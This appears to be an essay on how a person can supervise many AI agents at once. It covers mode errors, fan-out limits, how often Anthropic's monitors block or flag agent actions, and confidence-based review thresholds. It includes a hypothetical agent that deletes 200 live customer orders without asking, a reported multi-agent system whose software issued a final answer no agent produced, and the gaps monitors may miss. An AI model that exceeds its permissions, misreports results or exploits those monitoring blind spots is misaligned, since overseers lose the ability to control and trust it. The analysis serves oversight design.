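- The autonomy setting determines how far the agent goes before it stops and reports.

Suppose the supervisor types "Clear the old orders and import them again" in both of the shop sessions.

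| | Checkout test | Checkout repair |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Copy of the shop's data | Live shop |
| Permission level | Asks before deleting | Deletes without asking |
| Autonomy setting | Stops after each step | Continues until the task is finished |
| Effect of the command | Lists 200 copied orders and waits | Deletes 200 customers' orders, starts the import and moves on |

If the supervisor meant to address the test session, the deletion in the live shop is a wrong-object selection. If she meant the repair session but thought it was connected to the copy, it is a mode error. Asking her to confirm the session's name could catch only the first error.

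Supervisors can change these modes without realizing it. Clicking "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt also changes how the agent will treat later commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced ones. A person's habits may therefore leave some sessions requiring permission and others not.

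The agent can also change a mode. If it connects to the live database mid-task, a label set when the session began will still read "TEST". The display should take its label from the current connection and alert the supervisor when that connection changes. Pilots often failed to look at mode changes on a single aircraft, so a small change of label in one of several windows probably won't be enough to alert the supervisor.

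### Does fan-out work for agents?

The fan-out formula (neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one) assumes independent units, known neglect times and steady interaction times, but software agents can violate all three assumptions.

Agents that share work aren't independent. In the nine-agent project, a wrong finding posted to the forum could have misled the other eight. Two agents that edit the same files can each undo the other's changes, and the supervisor then has to sort out both sets of changes.

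Agents that rely on the same model provider can also fail together. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The sample included only failed runs, so 45% is not the crash rate for all runs. But if a fault like this hit ten agents at once, a supervisor could see ten finished tasks and no alarms.

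Neglect time is harder to establish for an agent than for a drone. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that conventional automation carries out a policy that someone specified beforehand, while an agent generates its course of action as it works. This is one reason for the difficulty, because engineers can test a drone's stored route before take-off but can't test a course of action that an agent hasn't generated yet.

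How long an agent has been working is a poor guide to whether its work is sound. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. An agent can spend most of that time building on an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, while the visible failure came much later. If steps take equal time, the fault would enter about 8 minutes into a 45-minute run.

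The 18% figure depends on an AI model's reading of each run. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the fault earlier than the step people marked as the decisive mistake. Even so, an agent's neglect time in a failed run is probably much shorter than the run.

Scores for long tasks have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time, so the result doesn't mean that a supervisor can safely leave the agent alone for 16 hours.

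The third assumption, that interaction time stays steady, fails if longer runs produce more work to check. Suppose an agent works acceptably for its whole run, and its supervisor needs 5 minutes to recall the task and read the result, plus 15 seconds for every minute the agent worked.

| Length of run | Review time | Fan-out | Fan-out if every review took 11.25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 11.25 minutes | 3.2 | 3.2 |
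| 45 minutes | 16.25 minutes | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 90 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 8 hours | 125 minutes | 4.8 | 43.7 |

Lengthening the run by 80%, from 25 to 45 minutes, raises fan-out by only 17%. With these numbers, fan-out can never reach 5, because the supervisor always spends at least a quarter as long reviewing as the agent spends working. In general, if each minute of work adds *b* minutes of review, fan-out stays below 1/*b* + 1. To supervise more agents, the supervisor has to reduce *b*, for example with good automatic tests, or leave some of the work unread.

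Long runs also waste more work when they fail. If a fault occurs 18% of the way through an eight-hour run and nobody checks until the end, the agent spends more than six and a half hours building on it. Restoring an earlier state may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

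An early check could save some of that time. More than half of the faults were present a quarter of the way through the run, and in 72% of the runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error. In most of those cases, no agent acted on it. A supervisor who read the plan and the first quarter of the run might do better, but the study didn't test this. It also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar warning signs, which would cause false alarms.

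### Deciding what to review

Once the agents produce more than a supervisor can read, the supervisor has to choose what to review. Foster describes this as oversight changing from issuing commands to allocating attention. Two ways to do this are sampling, which means reviewing some of the work at random, and escalation, which means sending a person the cases that look most likely to be wrong or harmful.

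Anthropic relies heavily on escalation. Mint reports that one monitor checks every action before it runs. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocks in the month, or about one every two minutes, which is too many for one person to investigate.

A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million. Dividing the total number of decisions by the number of transcripts gives only a few decisions per transcript, so the two totals may cover different groups of agents.

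The 50 are the highest-priority cases, so they reveal little about what the automated stages miss. To find that out, the company would need to review a random sample of transcripts that nothing had flagged. A small sample can find common faults but could easily miss rare, dangerous ones. If reviewers read 300 transcripts and found no problem, the true rate could still be 1%, which is at least half a million transcripts a week.

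### How much review an agent needs

Escalation saves time only if some signal distinguishes bad work from good. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such signal, the agent's stated confidence, on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. For each of 16 agent systems, they used half the questions to choose a confidence threshold and the other half to test it. Answers below the threshold went to human review. A system passed if the lower 95% limit for the combined accuracy of agent and reviewer reached 76%.

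Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Answers sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The size of the gap in review is less certain. A threshold can separate answers only at the confidence values a system outputs, so some systems overshoot the target and send far more work to review than they need to. Chatrath and colleagues therefore call the review share at a single target a noisy summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five distinct confidence values and met the target only by sending every answer to a person.

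No person reviewed these answers, but Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right result 90% of the time. In the third Microsoft study, people using the newer interface correctly judged 77% of agents' answers. If clinicians reviewing these records did no better, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. The comparison is loose, because clinicians may know these records better than the participants knew their tasks, and because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

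Meeting the target also leaves many errors in the unreviewed answers. The published figures imply that about 43 of Sonnet 5's 264 unreviewed answers were wrong, and about 50 of GPT-5.4's 228. The agents were confident in those answers, so a lower threshold for review wouldn't find them. A random sample of 20 of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers would have about a 97% chance of including an error, which would at least show the company that such errors exist.

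*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a review percentage becomes a policy only when someone works out how many cases it sends to people. If a review takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 in an eight-hour day, enough to support about 108 answers from Sonnet 5 or 82 from GPT-5.4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends naming the person who decides each escalated case, and having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.

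Low confidence shouldn't be the only reason for review, because an agent can report high confidence while deleting the wrong orders. A reasonable policy would have a person review every permanent change to a live system before the agent makes it, then the least confident of the remaining work, then a small random sample of the rest. The last two reviews can happen after the agent acts if the company can reverse the work.

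### Display choices for a fleet of agents

The table marks each choice as tested on agents, borrowed from another field, or untested. Even a test on agents may cover only part of the problem.

| Display choice | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unique agent name and project beside the box where the supervisor types | Borrowed from nuclear plants | Poor labelling contributed to 19 of 35 errors, but the study didn't measure the effect of better labels |
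| Each agent's window keeps its place until the supervisor closes it | Untested | Design judgement |
| Send button that shows the environment and permission level, such as "Send to LIVE, no approval needed" | Borrowed from aviation | The A320's display changed after the Strasbourg crash, without published error rates |
| Typing the project's name before a permanent deletion in a live system | Borrowed from hospitals | Re-entry reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 40% |
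| Requirements and assumptions linked to evidence | Tested on agents | People accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with it and 11 of 24 without it |
| Least confident work first in the review list | Tested on agents, with assumed reviewers | Confidence helped to find wrong answers, but much better for some systems than others |
| Time since the agent last changed anything outside its own window | Untested | Might have exposed the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner |
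| One alert for a shared fault, with the affected agents listed | Untested | Design judgement |
| Short list of urgent changes when the supervisor returns | Borrowed from ship supervision | Showed potential value after interruptions, but added workload at other times |

A team could compare the first three choices in an afternoon with a scripted test like the one for drones. The test could use eight sessions, two of them with similar names but different environments. It should run on harmless copies of the live systems, and some agents should finish and restart partway through, because that is when a supervisor's memory of which window is which goes out of date.

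With hundreds of agents, a window for each is impractical, so the supervisor has to work with groups. Grouping only by project would put the test and repair agents for the checkout page together, and one command would reach both. The display should separate live agents from test agents within each project. It should also show the full reach of a group command before the supervisor sends it, for example "Clear old orders: 14 test agents, 1 live agent".
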